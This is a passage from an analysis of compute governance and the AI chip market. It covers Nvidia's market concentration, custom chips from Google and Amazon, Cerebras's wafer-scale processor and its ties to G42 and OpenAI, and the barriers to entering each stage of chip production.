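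The most fundamental objection is to concentrated power itself. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the American plan to export chips, data storage and models together as a means to "grander imperial ambitions". In the founding paper on compute governance, Sastry and colleagues give a milder warning that companies may try to capture the regulators who control computing power, and that centralised power has been used to suppress dissent, entrench inequality and impose bad economic decisions. An attacker could also take over a mechanism for switching chips off remotely, or steal the information that a monitoring scheme collects.

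The proposed safeguards include yearly reviews of the rules, protection for whistle-blowers and inspectors inside the regulator. Consumer computing would also be exempt, so the rules would not affect almost anyone directly, since data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022. These safeguards limit how a government may use its power over compute, but the same governments would still hold that power.

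### Rules that work whoever makes the chips

Governments can also regulate AI developers, their models, how those models are used and the harm they cause. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. Those duties are the same whether the model was trained on chips from Nvidia, Google or Huawei.

Gomes describes a range of such tools. Regulators can require developers to test models by attacking them, accept audits and report incidents. Courts can hold a company liable for a modified model that it puts into a product, and prosecute people for foreseeable harm. Gomes also favours safeguards in hardware, because he thinks no single kind of rule is enough.

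Unlike rationing chips, liability leaves harmless uses alone, but it assumes that the offender can pay. Sastry and colleagues would reserve controls on computing power for harms too large for any company to compensate, such as catastrophes and serious threats to national security.

It also assumes that a court can reach the offender. A foreign developer whose government refuses to cooperate can ignore a judgment, and a state that builds AI for its armed forces is unlikely to penalise itself. Individuals can be just as hard to reach. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Someone who does this to a downloaded model for private use deploys no product and falls far below a threshold based on computing power.

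Withholding chips can restrain even a government or company that rejects every rule, but only until it finds another supplier. How well a rule binds a developer depends on where the developer does business, so new suppliers do not weaken it in the same way. As suppliers multiply, governments may keep much of their power over companies that want to sell in their markets but lose their power over those that do not.

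### Who should hold the power

Part of this dispute is about who should decide which countries may train the most capable AI, and evidence about chips cannot settle it. If the chokepoints lasted for fifty years and the controls worked perfectly, the five governments in Belfield's scheme could make that decision. An American official might call that a success, while a Brazilian official who accepted the same facts could still object that Brazil had no vote. An agency with wider membership would partly address that objection, but it would also give Washington less control, which people who want an American lead would see as a drawback.

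Other parts of the argument can be tested. If Nvidia's sales in China restrain Huawei, then Huawei's revenue, prices and investment should grow more slowly when Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips freely. A business survey gives some support to the idea that Chinese rivals gain the sales American companies lose. Nearly half of 175 members of the US-China Business Council said American controls and sanctions affected them, and about 61 per cent of those had lost sales to Chinese competitors, according to Seth in the South China Morning Post. But the survey covers many industries, and a lost sale does not show that the competitor's technology improved as a result.

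Testing Sacks's prediction requires evidence from outside China. Huawei would have to win customers who could have bought American chips, and keep them when better American chips came out. Sales to buyers Washington had refused would support his warning about refusals, but would be weak evidence of lock-in.

If the competition argument is right, chip prices and profit margins will fall as Google, Amazon and others offer alternatives to Nvidia. But if TSMC and the memory makers raise their prices instead, the new designers will have shifted profits to those suppliers without lowering the cost to buyers.

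## How concentrated the AI chip market still is

Competition among designers can lower prices only if buyers have alternatives, and in late 2025 most buyers still bought from Nvidia. Voronoi, a data graphics website, broke down the computing power of the AI chips that five large designers shipped in the fourth quarter. The last column shows the square of each share, and the sum is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI).

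| Designer | H100-equivalents | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6 | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100 | 4,823 |

An HHI of about 4,800 is far above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The market is as concentrated as one split equally among about 2.1 firms (10,000 divided by the index).

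The Huawei figure matches the one in Epoch AI's January 2026 table, *AI chip production*, and the Amazon figure fits an estimate that Epoch AI revised a few weeks later. The table cannot confirm the Nvidia and Google figures because it covers only the first weeks of that quarter for those two companies. Nvidia's share in the table for the previous quarter is similar, however.

### Where the estimates come from

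Most chip designers do not publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates this from what each company discloses. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue between chip models, using what executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. It estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures of 4 million and 3 million.

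The estimate for AMD uses the same method but less data, because the company reports AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. It relies mainly on AMD's statement that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

Google publishes no sales figures for its tensor processing units (TPUs), so Epoch AI estimates the number sold from the revenue of Broadcom, the American chip company that supplies them. Broadcom earned about $13 billion from custom accelerators in 2025, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of that. To convert this spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of each chip by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts. A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it.

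The other two estimates are rougher. For Amazon, Epoch AI first estimated a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut this to 1.4 million when Amazon disclosed that figure in February 2026. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, who disagree widely. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Epoch AI settled on about 800,000.

Errors of this size would not change the basic result. If Google's true figure were one and a half times the estimate, the HHI would be about 4,400, and if the estimate were one and a half times the true figure, it would be about 5,300. The five-company total leaves out smaller designers such as Cerebras, Intel and China's Cambricon. Epoch AI thinks the designers it does not track hold less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If many small firms added a tenth to the total, the HHI would fall to about 3,900.

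### Chips, computing power or money

Nvidia's share depends heavily on what one counts. The next table applies three measures to the third quarter of 2025, using the chip numbers and prices in Epoch AI's table, except that Amazon's figure uses the later, lower estimate.

| | Share of chips (%) | Share of computing power (%) | Share of spending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 42 | 64 | 79 |
| Google | 32 | 21 | 7 |
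| Amazon | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| AMD | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Huawei | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| HHI | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6,300 |

Nvidia has a larger share of computing power than of chips because each of its chips is faster. Its share of spending is larger still because its computing power costs more. Buyers paid Nvidia about $16,600 for each H100-equivalent in that quarter, while Google paid Broadcom about $4,500. Part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin. Google designs much of the TPU itself without charging itself a margin, so the figure for spending on TPUs includes little more than what it pays Broadcom.

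Some revenue figures leave out chips that a company makes for its own use. Among Nvidia, AMD and Huawei alone, Nvidia took 87 per cent of spending in that quarter. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a survey of Nvidia's rivals by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 90 per cent. It may also leave out in-house chips, but it does not explain how it got the number.

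Computing power is the best of the three measures for most questions about governance, because a rule about who may train large models concerns how much computing they can do. But H100-equivalents are a better guide to training than to running finished models, which depends more on memory. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that while the industry's raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times, its capacity to run AI agents grew much faster. Shares of that capacity could differ a good deal from those in the table.

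Spending is more useful for judging market power, because a company that can charge almost four times what Google pays for the same nominal speed has customers who find it hard to switch suppliers.

### Has Nvidia's share fallen?

In charts of all the AI chips sold since 2022, part of the fall in Nvidia's share comes from other companies' chips entering the data later. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google and in 2024 for everyone else. The charts therefore start with Nvidia at 100 per cent, even though Google had already been making TPUs for years.

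Nvidia's share changes much less when the same companies are compared over time. In the first quarter of 2023, Nvidia supplied 79 per cent of the computing power that it and Google together added. Its share rose to 87 per cent in the third quarter of that year, when developers were buying H100s as fast as Nvidia could deliver them, and was 75 per cent at the end of 2025.

All five designers can be compared from 2024. In that year, Nvidia's share was about 65 per cent and the market's HHI was about 4,600, according to Epoch AI's figures, with Amazon's again adjusted. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's share was almost the same and the HHI was slightly higher. The small rise may only reflect differences between the two versions of the data, but there is no sign that the market became less concentrated over those two years.

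The change was among Nvidia's rivals. Google's share of the total rose from about 14 per cent in 2024 to 22 per cent, while AMD's fell from about 11 per cent to 5. AMD still shipped about 65 per cent more computing power in the last quarter of 2025 than in an average quarter of 2024, but the whole market had grown to three and a half times its earlier size. AMD also had a bad first half of 2025, when one new chip sold poorly and export controls stopped sales of another that it had designed for China.

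The evidence for 2026 is thinner and mixed. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November. In June, Chen's *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (2026) had described Nvidia as gaining ground in inference (running finished models), where many of its rivals hope to do best. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in its latest quarter, according to 虎嗅网, but that includes server processors as well as AI chips.

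Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculated that Nvidia's chips make up only 39 per cent of the computing infrastructure that leading AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted to buy, as 东方财富网's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) reported. The drop from 83 per cent to 39 in the headline is not a like-for-like comparison, because the 83 per cent is Nvidia's share of all AI chip revenue between 2023 and 2025, which is a different measure and covers a different group of buyers. Anthropic already relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, so Nvidia's share among the laboratories was probably already below its share of the whole market. The 39 per cent is still good evidence that some of the biggest buyers plan to get less than half of their computing power from Nvidia.

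### How cloud companies came to design chips

The contracts reflect years of work by Google and Amazon on custom chips, which both companies had a strong financial reason to develop. A high-end Nvidia accelerator sells for about $30,000, and Nvidia keeps about 75 per cent of its revenue as gross profit. A company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips can save billions by designing its own, even if they are slower.

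Google's engineers decide on the TPU's overall architecture, and Broadcom turns this into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates that about 60 per cent of what Google pays is Broadcom's gross profit. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. Broadcom's margin is lower than Nvidia's, but a company that commissions a custom chip still pays a supplier's profit.

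Amazon does more of the work in-house, through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought. It also uses two outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip, but they reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the cost of a Trainium2 at about $4,000. The chip's rated speed is two-thirds that of an H100, which sells for more than $20,000.

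Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are further behind:

- **Meta** also works with Broadcom. It said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.
- **Microsoft** has put its Maia chips into use but has published little about them. Epoch AI believes that Microsoft and Meta each make far fewer custom chips than Google or Amazon.
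- **OpenAI** is developing a chip called Jalapeno, again with Broadcom.

Broadcom is therefore involved in three of these five programmes, and a problem there could delay chips for Google, Meta and OpenAI. The three are less independent as sources of supply than a list of chip designers suggests. Broadcom's role also makes it easier for regulators to track chip volumes. For TPUs, at least, Broadcom places the orders with TSMC, so it should know how many chips Google is getting.

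### From in-house chips to outside customers

A chip that stays in its designer's data centres gives other buyers no alternative to Nvidia. Google and Amazon first made their chips available to outsiders by renting them out through their cloud services, and Anthropic became an important customer of both.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that Anthropic uses between 60 and 90 per cent of all Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It estimates that two data-centre sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million of these chips running by the end of 2025, out of the 1.4 million that Amazon had deployed. Trainium's place in the market thus depends largely on one customer, which is reportedly trying to develop its own chip.

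Google also sells its TPU hardware. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* describes three ways to get access to TPUs. Customers can rent them in Google's cloud, buy whole systems for their own data centres, as Anthropic does, or use a cloud joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone. In August 2026 Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, forecast that Google would sell $84 billion of TPU systems in 2027, with a combined power draw of 3.2 gigawatts. That is about three times what AMD's data-centre business would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. If Google sells even half that amount, it will replace AMD as the main alternative to Nvidia for companies that want to own their chips.

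These sales will also change the statistics. Epoch AI has valued TPUs at the price Google pays Broadcom, and plans to take account of what outside customers pay. Nowak expects Google to earn a gross margin of 30 per cent, so a chip that costs Google $12,000 would sell for about $17,000. Nvidia's share of spending would then fall even if every company shipped as many chips as before, and commentators may mistake this for a loss of customers.

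Google's sale of TPUs to other companies matters more for governance than its growing market share. While TPUs stayed in Google's buildings, a regulator could ask Google where they were. Once other companies own TPUs, they can resell or move them, as they can with Nvidia's chips.

### Several designers under one government

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, supplied 97 per cent of the computing power in the fourth-quarter figures. Chinese designers matter a great deal inside China but so far supply very little of the global total, even though the figures miss some of their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* counts 1.65 million AI chips from Chinese makers, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI attributes to Huawei and Cambricon for 2025. If the missing chips are about as fast as Cambricon's, they would add less than 2 per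 cent to the world's computing power for the year.

The US government can therefore still reach nearly all of the world's supply by regulating American companies, but it has to regulate more of them. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would have covered 66 per cent of the computing power shipped in that quarter. Adding Google would have raised this to 87 per cent, and adding AMD and Amazon as well would have raised it to 97 per cent.

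## Cerebras and other new chip designers

Cerebras Systems, a Californian company founded in 2016, is too small to appear in those figures. It is still a useful test case for whether a new designer changes what governments can control, because its chip needs neither the memory nor the packaging that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon compete for.

### A processor the size of a wafer

A foundry normally prints the same chip many times on a silicon wafer and then cuts the chips apart. Cerebras instead has TSMC leave them joined and add wiring across the gaps where the cuts would go. The result, the Wafer-Scale Engine, is a single square processor of 46,225 square millimetres. It is about 21.5 centimetres wide and takes up about 65 per cent of a standard 30-centimetre wafer. The largest chips before it measured about 840 square millimetres, according to the prospectus for Cerebras's stock-market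 listing (Cerebras 2026).

Engineers had wanted to build such a chip for decades, but every wafer has flaws. Suppose wafers average one flaw per ten square centimetres (an invented figure). A GPU chip of 8 square centimetres would then have 0.8 flaws on average, and about 45 per cent would have none (*e*^−0.8). A processor of 462 square centimetres would average about 46 flaws, and only about one in 10²⁰ would have none.

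Cerebras therefore designed a processor that works despite its flaws. It has about 900,000 small cores, and Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* notes that it also has plenty of spares. The system finds the faulty cores, shuts them down and sends data around them. In the example, 46 flaws would disable about 46 cores, or 0.005 per cent of the total. Memory chip makers already used this method. The share of usable wafers still varies, so Cerebras has to allow for some waste when ordering.

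A processor this large has room for a lot of memory. The type Cerebras uses, SRAM, stores data in the processor's own transistors. It is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per byte. Speed matters because a language model generates its answer in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the processor must read the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. The Wafer-Scale Engine can read its entire 44 gigabytes in about two millionths of a second. Nvidia's B200 needs about 5.5 thousandths of a second to read the same amount from HBM, 2,625 times as long. Cerebras advertises answers only up to 15 times as fast as those from leading GPU systems, presumably because other steps also take time.

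The drawback is memory capacity. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At 44 gigabytes per wafer, it needs 23 wafers. Four of Nvidia's B300s, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, could hold the same model. Both systems need extra memory for users' conversations. The 23 wafers contain as much silicon as about 660 B200s. They can also do far more work than four GPUs, so this is not a fair comparison of efficiency, but it does show that Cerebras replaces HBM with a great deal of extra silicon from TSMC.

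### What Cerebras still has to buy

Cerebras avoids the shortages of HBM and CoWoS packaging that limit most of its rivals. Its processors therefore add to the world's computing power instead of displacing other companies' chips, as long as TSMC has spare wafers. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that chief executive Andrew Feldman told analysts in November 2026 that long waits for GPUs create an opportunity for Cerebras.

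This also weakens one means of control, because a government that tried to count or ration AI chips through the three HBM makers would miss every processor Cerebras sells.

The gap may be smaller in practice, because some customers plan to use Cerebras systems alongside ordinary accelerators. Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (2026) describes a partnership in which Amazon's Trainium3 chips process the user's prompt and Cerebras systems generate the answer. Trainium3 uses HBM, so such a service still depends on the memory makers. StorageNewsletter's *Cerebras Systems* (2026) lists a similar partnership with AMD. Cerebras also expects its future processors to need more advanced packaging.

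Cerebras depends on TSMC more than most chip designers do. TSMC makes all its wafers, on a 5-nanometre process that uses EUV machines. The two companies developed the manufacturing method together, and Cerebras would need a new one if it moved to another foundry. Yet TSMC has made no long-term commitment to supply Cerebras, and it serves competitors that buy far more wafers. Cerebras warns investors that TSMC could reduce or stop deliveries at short notice. A government that can set rules for TSMC could therefore halt Cerebras's production.

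Cerebras also relies on other firms' tools to design and test its chips, and its systems need as much electricity and cooling as any large AI installation. OpenAI has agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing power, and a cluster that draws 25 megawatts is usually visible to satellites.

### The customers in Abu Dhabi

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and at first found few buyers. Its revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $290.3 million in 2024, but 85 per cent of the 2024 figure came from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. G42 had also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares.

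Cerebras applied to list on the stock market in September 2024, but its planned sale of shares to G42 delayed the listing. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, was examining the sale because of G42's past ties with Huawei, according to EnterpriseAM. G42 had, however, signed an agreement with the US government to cut those ties and sell its Chinese investments.

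The two companies then changed the deal so that G42 would buy non-voting shares. They withdrew their notice to the committee because they believed it had no jurisdiction over such shares, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. On 31 March 2025, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, as Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reported.

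Cerebras withdrew its IPO application in October 2025 (Renaissance Capital, *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO*, 2026). *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026) links the withdrawal to scrutiny of G42. That review can hardly be the whole explanation, since Cerebras had announced its clearance six months earlier.

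Cerebras's revenue rose to $510 million in 2025. G42's share of it fell to 24 per cent, but another 62 per cent came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, which accounting rules treat as a related party of G42. Together the two provided 86 per cent, about the same as G42 alone the year before. Cerebras made an operating loss of $146 million but reported a profit of $237.8 million because of a $363 million accounting gain, which Futurum traces to the G42 share agreement.

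### OpenAI and the stock market

In January 2026 Cerebras announced a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, about 39 times Cerebras's revenue for the previous year. The contract covers 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which OpenAI can expand to two gigawatts by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* (2026). OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion. In return, according to the investment site MicroVentures, OpenAI gained the right to acquire about 33.4 million non-voting shares in stages as the companies meet milestones.

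With that contract signed, Cerebras applied again in April to go public and began trading on 14 May. It sold 30 million shares at $185 each, raising $5.55 billion, and the price more than doubled when trading opened. The banks running the sale then bought more shares, bringing the total raised to $6.38 billion, according to Cerebras (2026).

Cerebras's revenue was $210.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 per cent on a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Cerebras prefers a figure of $230.9 million, which adjusts for shares promised to customers and for costs it passes on to them. The company was still losing money. It had $26 billion of unfilled orders, much of it from OpenAI, and had just added Microsoft as a customer.

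Cerebras remains tiny next to Nvidia. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for its quarter ending in October 2025, while Cerebras had revenue of about $136 million in nearly the same three months, or 0.27 per cent as much. Nvidia's data-centre business took in more on an average day of that quarter than Cerebras did in all of 2025. The OpenAI contract, which runs for several years, is worth about two-fifths of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that quarter.

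A regulator that ignored Cerebras because of its small market share could overlook enough computing power to train a frontier model, if one buyer had most of it. In May 2026 Cerebras said it had deployed more than 100 exaflops, or 10²⁰ operations per second, but did not state the precision of the arithmetic. That equals about 50,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, and about 100,000 if it refers to 16-bit ones. The five largest designers shipped at least 45 times as much in the last quarter of 2025 alone, but even 50,000 H100s fall within Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

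### What happens to chip start-ups

Few start-ups have got as far as Cerebras. Groq, another Californian company, offered one of the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Like Cerebras, it built its chips around fast SRAM and sold quick answers from AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia made a deal with Groq that reportedly cost $20 billion. Futurum calls the deal a defensive acquisition, though Groq described it as a non-exclusive licence and said it would remain independent. Either way, Nvidia gained Groq's technology, along with its founder and several senior colleagues.

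Other start-ups have had mixed fortunes.

| Designer | Foundry | Main fast memory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq (US) | GlobalFoundries | SRAM | Licensed its technology to Nvidia, 2025 |
| SambaNova (US) | TSMC | HBM | Cut about 15 per cent of its staff and discussed a sale to Intel, 2025 |
| Etched (US) | TSMC | HBM | Raised $120 million, 2024 |
| Tenstorrent (US and Canada) | GlobalFoundries, TSMC | Graphics memory | Raised about $700 million, 2024 |
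| Graphcore (UK) | TSMC | SRAM | Bought by SoftBank of Japan, 2024 |
| Untether AI (Canada) | TSMC | SRAM | Closed, 2025 |

Four of these six companies did without HBM, so Cerebras is not unusual in this respect. Start-ups have a good reason to avoid a component that bigger customers buy up in advance. But all six used established foundries. Groq and Tenstorrent had GlobalFoundries as an alternative to TSMC, but because it is an American company, they were still within reach of the US government.

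More companies will probably disappear. In *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, Peddie counted 108 companies offering AI processors in 2025 and expected about 25 to survive to 2030. He thinks the most likely survivors are companies that make chips for connected devices and for computing outside data centres, where profit margins are too low to interest the big companies. If he is right, well under 25 start-ups will be selling data-centre accelerators in 2030.

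That would make regulation simpler, but a failed start-up's chips may keep running for years after the company has closed, with nobody left to update their software or tell a regulator who bought them. If a foreign buyer acquires the start-up, its designs and engineers may come under another government's laws.

### Control over owners, customers and chips

CFIUS looks at who owns a company. Once G42 had agreed to take non-voting shares in Cerebras, the two companies thought the committee had nothing left to review, but G42 still provided most of Cerebras's revenue.

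G42's influence over Cerebras probably came much more from its orders and advance payments than from votes. Executives, employees and other holders of a special class of shares held 99.2 per cent of the votes after the listing, so ordinary voting shares would have given G42 little say. G42 also profited from the relationship, because between December 2025 and April 2026 Cerebras gave it the right to buy 3.5 million shares for one cent each. At the listing price those shares were worth about $650 million.

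Cerebras has export licences to send its current and next systems to G42 and the university, on condition that all three follow strict rules to prevent anyone from diverting or misusing the technology. The US government can revoke a licence even after Cerebras has built the machines, so it can control a small designer's exports as easily as Nvidia's.

If the US government blocked sales to the United Arab Emirates, Nvidia would lose some revenue, but in 2025 Cerebras would have lost most of its business. An American start-up that depends on a foreign customer has a strong motive to lobby for export licences, and officials have a reason to hesitate before refusing them. A review of share ownership would not remove that pressure. Cerebras also tells investors that licensing rules may encourage customers to buy from suppliers in China, Europe and Israel, which is similar to Nvidia's argument.

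Other governments may gain similar influence. In November 2025 Cerebras launched Cerebras for Nations, a programme that offers to build AI supercomputers with foreign governments. A large government order could matter a great deal to a company of Cerebras's size. The buyer would depend less on Nvidia but would still need an American export licence.

OpenAI's contract has made Cerebras less dependent on Abu Dhabi but newly dependent on a US customer. OpenAI can end some or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers late, and Cerebras might then have to repay the loan immediately. The two companies have also agreed to design future models and hardware together. OpenAI could use its influence to press Cerebras to adopt a safety feature, or to resist one.

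The contract also affects where the chips are. Cloud and other services made up 67 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 29 per cent a year earlier. Cerebras used to sell mainly hardware, which went to its customers' buildings, but it now runs more of its machines itself. They are in data centres it leases in the United States and Canada, where American and Canadian regulators can ask who is using them. Google is doing the opposite by selling TPUs to outside customers.

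Cerebras's design could matter more to governance than the company does. A country that cannot buy HBM might copy the design and put all the memory on a giant processor. It would not need the newest factories, since Cerebras built its first engine on a 16-nanometre process and its second on a 7-nanometre one. The second held 40 gigabytes, only slightly less than the present one, so a trillion-parameter model would need 25 wafers instead of 23. China's foundries can make 7-nanometre chips, but Cerebras says its technology took a decade of invention and engineering. Wafer-scale chips would also increase China's need for advanced wafers, which its foundries struggle to produce, and each copy of such a model would use a lot of their limited capacity.

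## What it takes to enter each stage of chip production

Cerebras delivered its first systems four years after its founding. It could move that fast because TSMC already had a factory able to make its wafers. A company competing with TSMC or its suppliers would need much more time and money.

Akimitsu's concentration indices give a first comparison of the stages. They describe the industry as of July 2026, mostly using market shares from 2025. The last column converts each index into the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

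| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The figures are less precise than they look, because the shares come from market research firms that define and measure their markets differently. Akimitsu set the lithography figure at the maximum because ASML has no competitor, rather than measuring it. The packaging figure is a minimum, because it is 90 squared and leaves out TSMC's rivals, whose individual shares he did not have. It also depends on what counts as advanced packaging. CoWoS is TSMC's own technology, and an analyst who counted more of the rival methods would get a lower number.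 The design software figure is probably too low, since it seems to cover tools for every kind of chip, and engineers who design the most advanced chips have less choice.

Akimitsu gives no index for leading-edge foundries, only an estimate that 92 per cent of production is in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95 per cent of world capacity at 5 nanometres and below. That share alone gives an index of about 7,200 to 9,000, so foundries belong near packaging in the table.

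How soon a competitor could appear at each stage depends on what it would have to learn and build.

### Designing a chip

Chip designers have to guess what AI models will look like when the chip comes out, two or three years after they start. They also have to test the design exhaustively in software, because an error found only in the finished silicon can cost tens of millions of dollars and delay the chip by many months.

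Even so, this is the cheapest stage to enter. Etched raised $120 million and Tenstorrent about $700 million, and a company that lacks some of the skills can hire Broadcom or Marvell. Google, the strongest challenger to Nvidia, has been making TPUs for over a decade.

Chip design software is a much harder business to enter than chip design. The software has to predict how billions of transistors will behave on a particular foundry's process, often before the foundry has finished developing it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA work with the foundries during that development, which gives them the data they need. A newcomer has neither the data nor customers willing to risk an expensive chip on untested tools. It can start with a single tool, but building a complete set would probably take about ten years. The most likely challengers are Chinese companies, whose customers have had good reason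 to look for alternatives since the American export ban of 2025. AI models that write code could speed up the programming, but a newcomer would still need the foundry's data.

### Why CUDA keeps its users

A chip is of little use until programmers can run models on it. A neural network repeats a few kinds of operation, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Each operation needs a kernel, a small program that divides the work among the chip's processing units and keeps them supplied with data. A tuned kernel can run several times faster than a simple one.

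Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 and has since built large libraries of tuned kernels for it. Researchers write new methods for CUDA first because their colleagues have Nvidia chips, and those colleagues buy Nvidia chips because the new methods run on them. A customer who switches to another supplier has to replace the kernels and debugging tools and rebuild some of its staff's expertise.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI research papers mention particular chips. It projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, of which 44,715 (about 91 per cent) are of Nvidia chips. AMD has 472, fewer than half as many as Apple, whose chips are in ordinary Macs. Groq has 264 and Cerebras has 242. Many papers that use a start-up's chips have co-authors from that start-up.

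Research papers are a poor guide to which chips the largest developers use, because these developers publish less of their best work. Mentions of Google's TPUs in papers were on course to fall 7 per cent even as Google was selling more of the chips. OpenAI's contracts that disclose electrical power cover 26 gigawatts of computing, of which 16 will use chips from companies other than Nvidia. Anthropic's cover 6 gigawatts, of which 5 will use other companies' chips. Much of this capacity does not exist yet, but the contracts fit the view that CUDA has the weakest hold on the largest buyers.

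Most researchers do not write CUDA code. They describe a model once in PyTorch, a free framework, and PyTorch calls the right kernels for whatever chip is installed. In principle, they can change chips by editing a few lines. This works well for common operations but fails when a model relies on a new method that exists only as a CUDA kernel.

Compilers help close the gap by generating kernels automatically. Google's XLA does this for TPUs, and OpenAI's Triton works on both Nvidia and AMD chips. The generated kernels are often slower than the best hand-written ones.

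AI models can now do more of the hand-tuning. The work suits them because a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the same numbers as the old one and measure how fast it runs. If a start-up needed 500 kernels and an engineer spent two weeks on each (both figures are invented), the work would take one person about 20 years. AI agents working in parallel might do most of it in weeks. However, they have been trained on much less code for a new chip than for CUDA, and the start-up would still have to make thousands of chips work together reliably. Nvidia's engineers can also use AI to improve CUDA.

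The software barrier could fall quickly, because writing software doesn't require a factory. That would help new designers sell their chips, but they would still have to get them made.

### Leading-edge foundries

A modern processor goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps over several months. If each of 1,000 steps succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, and any failure ruined the chip, only about 37 per cent of the chips would work. At 99.99 per cent, about 90 per cent would. Real defects are more complicated, but because small error rates compound, a foundry's most valuable knowledge is the thousands of small adjustments its engineers have learned by making chips. Without that knowledge, a newcomer can buy the same machines and still produce mostly defective chips.

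A leading-edge factory costs around $20 billion or more. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and reached volume production there only in late 2024, even though it already had the knowledge. A new company would also have to develop the manufacturing process, which would probably take at least ten years.

Outside China, the serious challengers to TSMC are Samsung and Intel. Both already have EUV machines and advanced processes, so they need good yields and customers' trust more than new factories. Samsung is probably the stronger of the two for now, because it has more experience making chips for other companies. Tesla gave it a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025. But a designer moving a chip from TSMC to Samsung has to redo much of the physical design, which can take a year or more.

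For a chip designer choosing a manufacturer, the price of processor dies matters less than timely delivery and the chip's speed and energy efficiency. Processor dies made up only about 13 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Samsung's dies cost twice as much as TSMC's, the components would cost about 13 per cent more, which Nvidia could easily absorb.

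AI chips are also only a small part of what these foundries make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, but over 90 per cent of the HBM and CoWoS packaging.

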